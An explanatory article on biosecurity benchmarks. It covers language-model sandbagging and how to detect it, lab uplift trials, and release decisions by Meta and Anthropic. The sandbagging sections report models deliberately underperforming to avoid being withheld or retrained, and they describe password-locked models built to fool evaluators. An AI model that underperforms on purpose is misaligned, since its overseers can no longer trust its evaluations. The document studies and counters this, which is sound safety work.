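Researchers have also looked for models that underperform without being told to. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics. The model then learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Since the researchers had supplied the goal, underperforming to pursue it could still be a kind of obedience.

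Tice and colleagues tested a model without giving it the goal of underperforming. They told Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems, but planted a note in its files saying that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 5% and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. The model solved only 20 of 30 problems, and its reasoning often gave the threshold as a reason for answering wrongly. Two copies of the model with random changes to their weights each solved all 30.

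This is better evidence of unprompted sandbagging, but the effect disappeared when the team deleted one short phrase from the instructions. The team had also arranged for the model to read the note every time. Even then, the model still got two thirds of the answers right, well above its apparent target.

In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave 13 more recent open-weight models opportunities to misbehave. None reliably behaved well only when it suspected oversight. Some declined out of honesty, and others misbehaved while acknowledging that they were being tested. To study concealment, the team had to use models that others had trained to misbehave, or instruct models to hide a goal.

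*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says there is growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs. The experiments described here support the narrower conclusion that some models have underperformed in contrived situations, but none did so on WMDP without instructions or special training. Recent models often suspect they are being tested, but this alone does not show sandbagging, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

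### A blind trial of the detection methods

Taylor and colleagues tested how well evaluators can catch sandbagging when someone is trying to fool them. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging without knowing how they were made. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking and tic-tac-toe, but did not include WMDP.

Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on many tests, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were not made to underperform but had features meant to look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of the small Llama model, padded to look larger.

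The table shows the second team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging. In the first stage, the team could read answers, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second stage, it could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
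| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first stage and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 right answers on average, so the team did worse than chance both times. After the first stage, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The rules may have encouraged extreme answers, because the team needed to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagging model to win.

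The test was deliberately hard. In an easier practice round, where the first team had made little effort to deceive, the second team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest models. Five models are too few to give reliable error rates, but the exercise shows how each method can fail.

### Comparing scores on related tests

An evaluator can begin by comparing the WMDP score with scores on neighbouring subjects. If a model gets 85% on college biology and 28% on WMDP biology, it may be sandbagging, but data filtering or unlearning could also explain the gap. The evaluator should ask the developer whether it used either method and check that the size of the gap is plausible. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, for example, the strong filter cut the full WMDP biology score by 13 points and the MMLU score by less than two.

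WMDP's faulty questions can help show whether a low score reflects ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models knew little about dangerous biology but still scored 49% and 57% on the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A larger model that isn't holding back should probably do at least as well. If a larger model scores near 25% on those questions, ignorance of the subject is not a good explanation. The model may be sandbagging, or an unlearning method such as RMU may have disrupted its processing of the text.

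The pattern of mistakes can also help. A weak model mostly fails hard questions, while a model that holds back by getting questions wrong at random will miss easy ones too. Van der Weij and colleagues therefore proposed comparing accuracy at different levels of difficulty. The comparison can fail if a model imitates a real weaker one, as Cedar had learned to do. Its mistakes looked like the weaker model's, and the second team in the British exercise found nothing suspicious in its answers.

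The same methods also cast suspicion on models that were not holding back. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's answers suggested that its score of 49.9% on the science test might be a deliberate attempt to look neither weak nor strong. Yew seemed suspicious because it did worse than the team expected from a model of its apparent size.

Trying many prompts did not reliably show whether a model was holding back either. The team used conventional prompts and some that should have made no difference, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Some irrelevant prompts raised the scores of honest models, and Cedar improved less than Yew did. Oak's hacking score rose by eight points, and the team drew the right conclusion about Oak from this, but had no principled way to distinguish that rise from those in honest models.

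### Looking for scores below chance

A model that picks wrong answers on purpose may score lower than one that knows nothing. Psychologists use this idea to detect people who fake memory loss. Someone who has forgotten which of two pictures they saw will be right about half the time, so a much lower score suggests they recognise the right picture and avoid it.

Blind guessing on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions would score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 22.6% and 27.4%. A score of 20% would be very hard to explain as bad luck. The evaluator would first have to check that the scoring program had not counted refusals as errors and that each answer letter was correct equally often. If both checks pass, the most likely explanation is that the model can identify many of the right answers and is avoiding them.

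Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this test on three small models, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Cacioli told the models to underperform, but none of the 12 scores fell below the 10% expected by chance, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, had largely ignored the instruction, although they could avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to choose the least likely option, most of their scores fell below chance, to as low as 2.4%.

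Llama 3 8B did follow the instruction, but mostly by choosing options in the middle of the list. It picked E or F 58% of the time. On physics questions where E was the right answer, it scored 33 points higher than it did without the instruction.

Cacioli's follow-up (2026), *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options to check whether the model preferred certain positions or the text in them. Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after. It got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly.

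Evaluators can therefore check how evenly a model spreads its answers. One measure is normalised entropy. For four-option questions it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that go to letter $i$. It equals 1 if the model uses all four letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. A model that picks B 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.68. In Cacioli's follow-up, the ten-option version of this measure fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when Llama started to underperform.

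Checking whether a model's answers cluster on one letter takes little effort, but only one small model has shown this pattern, and a model that isn't holding back may also favour a letter when it has to guess. A more capable model could hold back without showing the pattern by spreading its wrong answers evenly across the letters.

A model that aims low enough can score below chance. Tice and colleagues told Phi-3-medium to get most answers wrong on the ARC science test, and found that random changes to its weights could raise its score about tenfold, so the score must have started below 10%. Guessing among four options would have earned about 25%. A check for below-chance scores would miss a model that holds back but aims for 25% or 40%, so a score at or above chance is not evidence of honesty.

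### Training the model on correct answers

If a model already has an ability, a little training on correct answers may be enough to bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on password-locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. WMDP is also multiple-choice, so evaluators should expect to need a similar number.

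In the British exercise, the second team trained some of the models on a single worked solution by a stronger model, which revealed that Cedar was holding back. The team ran out of time to train Yew at all or to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks. Later tests showed that the method would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 points.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team continued to suspect it. Most of the models became almost unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, where the computer opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Oak's gain was also much larger than the 13 points that its password unlocked. The method therefore shows that a model can do better, but not whether it had been holding back or by how much.

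The training examples need to come from the subject on which the model is suspected of sandbagging. Training on a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points because Cedar was sandbagging on both tests. Oak was sandbagging only on hacking, and training it on other tasks did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, but training on a subject outside the lock had little effect. Training on a few hundred history questions may therefore not reveal sandbagging on WMDP.

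A model trained on WMDP itself may learn new facts from the answers, or learn that the longest option is often right. An evaluator can reduce both problems by using only the 868 robust questions, training on about 300 of them and testing on the rest. Questions about the same fact should all go in either the training set or the test set. To estimate how much improvement to expect without sandbagging, the evaluator can give identical training to a model that lacks the knowledge, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. If the tested model rises from 27% to 45% and the comparison model gains three points, the tested model almost certainly had more knowledge than its first score showed.

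When nobody can write good examples, an evaluator can instead train the model by rewarding correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes produced a good answer for the training to reinforce. Earlier studies had found that training a model to stop refusing could restore hidden abilities, but in the British exercise it raised none of the scores and lowered many.

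Real sandbagging may be harder to undo than a password lock. In a small-scale experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock models that had learned the lock from the start instead of in later fine-tuning. A model with its own goal might also perform well on the training examples to avoid further changes, then underperform again elsewhere.

Haroen and colleagues' method is designed for a model that may be holding back. They train the model on invented documents that make it believe a notice, such as one saying that monitoring is switched off, and then check whether its behaviour changes when the notice appears. In one trial, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant told to conceal its goal of making sales by any means. Before the training, it hid a product's drawbacks in only 11% of conversations with the notice, often disclosing them because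 it suspected a trap. After the training, it hid them in 90%, while its behaviour in conversations without the notice changed little.

An evaluator could use the same approach to convince a model that a high score will have no consequences. If the score then rises, the model had probably been holding back. If it doesn't, the model may not have believed the documents. The training also tended to damage the models' reasoning until the team added a step to prevent this, and such damage could cause a low score on a knowledge test.

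### Examining the model's internal state

Tice and colleagues' random changes to the weights are another way to look for hidden ability. Adding noise should make an honest model worse, but it may break whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform before it destroys the knowledge. The team tested each model at many noise levels and calculated

$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}.$$

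Even a model answering normally will have a ratio slightly above 1, because one of the many noisy copies will do well by luck. On WMDP, the ratio was between 1.01 and 1.07 for models answering normally and between 1.18 and 3.12 for sandbagging ones. Across all the tests, a simple classifier distinguished the two groups 96% of the time, even for models it had not been trained on.

Noise was much less effective on the models from the British exercise. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they did well, and noise sometimes improved performance even after the researchers had supplied the password. A large ratio is good evidence of hidden ability, but a small one does not rule it out.

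Evaluators can also train a probe to recognise dishonesty in a model's activations. In the British exercise, probes worked best in the first stage. Their readings were higher for Cedar than for an honest model on many tests. But they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and they could not distinguish Oak with its password from Oak without it. The second team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the Cedar readings.

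Probes have since improved. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a probe on 163,016 examples of true and false statements. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Those error rates are low, but most of the probe's alarms could still be false if lies are rare. If 10 of 1,000 denials were lies, the probe would catch about nine of them and flag about 30 honest ones, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. Denying a goal is also different from deliberately choosing a wrong answer on a multiple-choice test. Before relying on a probe for WMDP, an evaluator should check that it can detect deliberate wrong answers from models whose knowledge is already known.

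Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes asking 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models that had not been trained to do it. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three questions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on six, while three other models made no false confessions.

### Deciding what score to use

For a safety decision, an evaluator often doesn't need to know why a score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any sandbagging, because this worked much better than trying to identify which models were sandbagging. The evaluator can then estimate what the model knows from its score on held-out questions after training, without having to decide whether any improvement means it had been sandbagging.

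The cause of a low score matters more if the developer may have hidden the knowledge on purpose, because the developer's other test results would then be suspect too. In that case, someone else should fine-tune the model and choose the questions. Outsiders can do this with any open-weight model, but they need the developer's permission to fine-tune a closed-weight one. Without that access, they should report a low score as unconfirmed.

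## Comparing scores with what people can do with a model's help

A high score can also mislead, even if it accurately reflects the model's knowledge. A model's knowledge of virology makes a person more dangerous only if that person can use it. They have to ask good questions, recognise bad advice, obtain materials and carry out the physical work, and a test like WMDP measures none of this.

A quiz question about flat beer includes a clear description of the problem. But a real beginner might tell the model only that the beer "tastes wrong" and get sensible advice about a different fault.

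Bad advice is a bigger problem, because beginners often can't recognize it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a complete cloning project, in which a biologist joins pieces of DNA and copies the result in bacteria. The leading models could handle many steps but did not reliably combine them into a workable plan. Their failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew cloning could see the mistakes.

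Occasional mistakes also add up over a long project. If a project depends on ten pieces of advice and each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. An expert would catch some of the errors, but a beginner might discover them only after weeks of failed work.

### What an uplift trial compares

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to attempt the same task with or without a model. Uplift is either the difference between the two groups' success rates, $p_M - p_C$, or their ratio, $p_M / p_C$, where $p_M$ is the rate with the model and $p_C$ is the rate without it. Readers need both figures. If 97% of people with the model still fail, compared with 99% without it, the model has tripled the success rate but raised it by only 2 percentage points.

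The comparison group should have everything an attacker could use without the model, such as search engines, scientific papers and videos, and the same equipment and time as the group with the model. Otherwise the model gets credit for facts that anyone could have looked up. The organisers also have to block other language models, including the AI summaries in search results. The group with the model should keep its internet access, as a real user would.

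An internet-only comparison group becomes less realistic as more people use language models. To measure what a new model adds, an evaluator could let the comparison group use the best existing models. But a small difference would then show only that the new model gives little more help than those models, which may already give substantial uplift.

The best-known early trials, by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, tested planning and did not require participants to make a plan work in a laboratory. RAND found little difference between attack plans written with a model and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found that accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither of which was statistically significant.

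### Active Site's laboratory trial

The largest public trial of laboratory work ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they probably found the scientific literature easier to follow than most people would.

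An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters. Before the assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models. The internet-only group could read online forums but not post questions, and firewalls blocked known AI tools.

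Participants had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus that cannot replicate by itself. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

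Before the trial began, the team chose its main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table shows the results, with the figures for single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
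| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The effect of the models could therefore be anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher success rate.

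The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore probably have missed an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A repeat would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an increase.

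The best evidence of uplift came from growing cells, where the model group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance among all participants ($P = 0.059$). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group, and the difference was significant ($P = 0.025$). But this was one of several comparisons, and the tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an improvement. Leaving out people who attended less also weakens the random assignment, since the models may have affected who stayed.

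Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the most useful single estimate from the trial, though the team chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded. A very large average effect looks unlikely, but both no effect and a doubling remain plausible.

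Participants with models also got further through the tasks. They had a higher completion rate than participants without models on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps.

The results surprised most forecasters. Before they were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%.

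### Where the models' help fell short

Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. They used them in very different ways, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong with an experiment. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description.

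Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between the models' test scores and the trial's results. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, and an expert can judge the answers, but a beginner may not write such questions or judge the answers well. The participants may also have needed more practice with the models than a four-hour course provided.

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. It pointed to a third explanation, that the models' advice was often wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues focused on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. They could make both choices on a computer, so a model should have been especially useful.

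The original analysis made this step look easy. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and the team recorded 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) produced the correct DNA, so most of them seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces and four more the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate the original figures implied.

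If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the model group, would have produced the correct DNA, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This is a generous estimate, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it shows that wrong advice could have hidden a substantial effect.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models had. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But checking new models for the old models' mistakes can't reveal new kinds of mistake, and no beginner in this trial has used the newer models' advice in the laboratory. The failed plans in *BenchBench-Cloning*, published a month earlier, are a reason to expect some serious errors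 to remain.

### What the trial says about the tests

Active Site had chosen its models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of cloning questions. The reanalysis suggests that these scores were not a good guide to the quality of the models' advice, at least for this task, because the models often failed at work that required no physical lab skill. If poor lab technique had been the only problem, the scores could still have been a good guide.

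Misreading the scores was part of the problem. The best model on the Virology Capabilities Test in mid-2025 scored about twice as high as the experts, yet got more than half of the questions wrong. A model can outscore experts on a very hard test and still be too unreliable for a beginner to follow.

The benchmark questions also contained the facts needed to answer them, whereas participants had to work out which facts mattered and give them to the model. Evaluators could make their tests more realistic by including the vague and incomplete prompts that beginners write.

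A second trial, by Scale AI and SecureBio, had a different result using written questions and computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes how the organisers recruited ten people without a science background for the written questions and 47 with a technical background for the computer tasks. Across eight benchmarks, people with models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). People with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, but did worse than the models alone.

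So even on written questions, people did not make full use of the models' ability. Most of the uplift they did gain did not appear in Active Site's laboratory trial, although the people, tasks and measures were too different for a direct comparison. A trial in which beginners answer benchmark questions with a model's help is therefore a poor substitute for a laboratory trial.

Experts may gain more because they can spot errors. In a planning trial of 33 biologists with PhDs that Anthropic reported in 2026, access to a model raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.64 out of 1. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and the biologists did not carry them out.

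### The dispute over hands-on skill

Researchers disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge provides. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades, and that the hard part is carrying them out. By watching more experienced colleagues and failing repeatedly, biologists learn to notice when a solution looks slightly wrong or equipment is drifting, which a written procedure can't fully teach. Someone working alone might see an experiment fail and not know why for weeks.

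Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and harmed nobody, because it made several mistakes. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that Olvera exaggerated the skill needed for most of this work, and that the cult was unusually incompetent. The cult's failure shows that money and scientific degrees are not always enough, but one case can't settle how much skill the work requires.

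SecureBio made the opposing case in October 2026. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure correctly, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented problems. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the basic skills.

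Jia and colleagues argue that such skills are common, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that US universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. But most of those students had teachers and worked in laboratories that other people had set up, so the figures are better evidence that ordinary people can learn the techniques than that someone can learn them alone and in secret.

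Active Site's trial supports parts of both arguments. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, although experts had expected this task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Far fewer people assembled DNA or produced the virus. The reanalysis suggests that bad advice caused some of the failures in DNA assembly, but at least 59% of the people with a workable plan still did not succeed.

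The cell-growing result also shows why low uplift is not always reassuring. A model may add little because a task is too hard for beginners even with help, or because beginners can already do it with free videos. In the second case, the danger may still be large.

Both sides need to know which skills an attacker needs and how much time the attacker has to learn them. The trial gave people 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. A determined person could practise for a year, but would also have to find a laboratory and buy materials, which Active Site supplied. Nobody can publish a full list of the skills that a real attack requires, so outsiders can't check much of Jia and colleagues' claim about the simplest route.

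Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluding that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They argue that people can break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities, some of which a model could explain in words. Their examples are evidence of what models can say, whereas Active Site tested whether beginners could act on such advice. Most could not, even with far less dangerous material.

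Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests written in everyday language into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. AutoDNA's developers did not measure how much it would help a beginner, and they demonstrated it only on DNA and RNA, not on cells.

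### From a score to an estimate of risk

An uplift trial measures real-world risk more closely than a benchmark does, but it still omits most of what is needed to calculate that risk. Turner's review of biosecurity benchmarks also draws on research into unlearning, developers' safety policies and the screening of DNA orders to cover the rest.

A simple formula shows why the subject is so broad. If $N$ people try to cause harm in a year, each succeeds with probability $p$, and a success causes average damage $D$, the expected harm is

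$$N \times p \times D.$$

A WMDP score is indirect evidence about one influence on $p$. Active Site's trial measured part of $p$ directly, but only for beginners working alone on a harmless version of the task. Neither measures how many people would try ($N$) or how much damage they would do ($D$). A model could also affect $N$ by making an attack seem easier, or $D$ by leading someone to a more dangerous agent. DNA screening and other defences may lower $p$ no matter how good the model's advice is.

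The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey estimated the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. It was 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models completed the core tasks and only 5% of the others did. They therefore expected a fivefold uplift to roughly double the risk. These are opinions about a rare event, and the forecasters had already misjudged the trial's results.

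### What would validate a benchmark

A benchmark would be a valid guide to uplift if models with higher scores gave people more help and evaluators could use the score to predict how much. Testing this requires several models with a wide range of scores. Active Site's participants could switch freely among three companies' models, so the trial produced a single estimate for all the models and can't show whether the higher-scoring ones helped more. Reflection AI did compare two models, but almost everyone in its trial scored zero.

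A better trial would give each group a different model, include a group with only the internet, and set every group the same tasks. A model's uplift would be how much better its group did than the internet-only group. If five models scored 40%, 55%, 70%, 80% and 90% on WMDP biology, and their uplift rose steadily with their scores, that would be initial evidence that the scores predict uplift. A pattern in five results could easily be luck, so the researchers should then use a sixth model's score to predict its uplift before measuring it.

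The models should also differ in ways that separate hazardous knowledge from general ability. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote for the evaluation group METR (2026) that scores on many benchmarks appear highly correlated. A model that does well on WMDP will therefore usually do well on mathematics too, so either score might predict uplift. One of the models should be a capable one trained on filtered data. If it scored low on WMDP but gave as much uplift as the same model trained on unfiltered data, WMDP would be measuring the wrong thing. The same design could test Ellison and colleagues' theory that the harder benchmark tasks are relevant to risk.

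Such a trial would be large. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Righetti argues that most of the cost is fixed and that letting participants use another model is easy. But estimating the uplift from each model requires a separate group of participants for each one. If success rates were as low as those for the core tasks, a trial with five models and a comparison group would need about 1,800 participants.

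Researchers could use fewer participants if they measured tasks that about half of people complete. Detecting a rise from 55% to 69%, the difference Active Site saw in growing cells, would take about 145 people per group. But success at one easier task is less direct evidence about whether people could complete a whole project.

A cheaper first step is to check whether WMDP scores predict good advice. Researchers could give each new model the prompts that Active Site's participants wrote and have experts mark the replies without knowing which model produced them. If scores did not predict the quality of the advice, a laboratory trial would be unlikely to find that they predicted uplift either. If scores did predict it, researchers could use the new trials that METR has proposed, about one every six months, to check whether better advice led to more success in the laboratory.

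## Using the results in a decision to release a model

Companies release new models far more often than anyone can run laboratory trials, so they usually have to decide using knowledge scores, a few harder tests and expert opinion. Similar evidence can lead to different decisions. In September 2025, Meta released a model's weights, arguing that it was no more dangerous than models people could already download. Earlier that year, Anthropic added protections to a model because it could not show that the model was safe without them.

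### Meta's comparison with models already released

Code World Model (CWM) is an open-weight model for writing and analysing code. Before releasing it, Meta compared it with three popular open-weight models. The table gives their WMDP scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 | 63.6% ± 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 70.5% ± 2.0 |
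| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 | 61.4% ± 2.1 |

In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta concluded that CWM performed at or below the level of similar open models and was unlikely to add to the risks they already posed. Results on harder tests were consistent with this conclusion. CWM scored 23.8% on text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, close to the expert baseline of 22% and well below gpt-oss-120b's 40.7%. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice computers, even though Meta told them what kinds of flaw to look for and supplied the result of any step they failed.

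This argument is strong for an open-weight model. Nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, and someone who wanted help with biology would probably do better with gpt-oss-120b than with CWM.

The one exception on WMDP was cybersecurity, where CWM scored 2.2 points higher than gpt-oss-120b. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from CWM being about one point behind to about five points ahead. The other two models scored clearly higher than CWM on the same questions, so its lead over gpt-oss-120b only slightly weakens Meta's conclusion.

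The argument would cause more trouble if every developer relied on it. Suppose each developer may release a model that scores up to two points above the best one available, because a gap that small is within the margin of error. Each release then raises the limit for the next. After ten releases, the best model could score 20 points higher, although no single decision looked risky.

A developer could also compare its model with a different rival on each test. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP scores in all three fields, gpt-oss-120b the highest on the virology test, and Qwen3-Coder the highest on one of Meta's private tests of laboratory procedures. CWM did not come close to matching the best score on every test, but a model that did would pass each comparison while being more capable overall than any of the three rivals.

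The comparison's biggest weakness is its assumption that the risk from existing models is acceptable. If gpt-oss-120b already gives attackers serious help, a second model that gives the same help may add little risk, but the total risk is still high. Meta's scores are good evidence of how much risk CWM adds, but they provide almost no evidence of the total risk.

### Anthropic's decision to protect Claude Opus 4

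When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it release a model if it either showed that the model was far enough below certain capability thresholds or added a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model would cross the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

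Anthropic added the safeguards without having determined that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. Its reason, in a statement that Ho and Berg quote, was that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but expected that a later model might.

Anthropic describes filters that check requests and answers as the model runs, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and monitoring for attacks that succeed. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the weights because they are so large.

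Anthropic wanted the filters to stop the model from guiding someone through a long series of weapons-related tasks, not to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Many WMDP questions ask for single facts, so a model with the filters could still answer them. A WMDP score can therefore help a developer decide whether to add safeguards like these, but it is a poor test of whether they work.

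Ho and Berg examined the decision a few weeks later and thought it largely justified. The available tests could not establish whether Opus 4 would help an amateur make a weapon. Models had reached high scores on most public benchmarks, and few tests covered the physical work of making one.

If developers add protections whenever they cannot rule out danger, the filters on harmless models will block some legitimate research. This problem will grow as models improve, because more harmless ones will do too well on knowledge tests for anyone to clear them. Anthropic limited the problem by reserving the right to remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

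The policy also works only if suitable safeguards are ready. A developer without them would have to hold the model back, which gives it a strong incentive to conclude that the danger can be ruled out. Outsiders may be unable to check that conclusion. Ho and Berg complained, for example, that Anthropic did not explain how it had chosen some of its test thresholds. Anthropic (2026) has since admitted that ruling out danger under its threshold for automating AI research required more subjective judgement than it would like.

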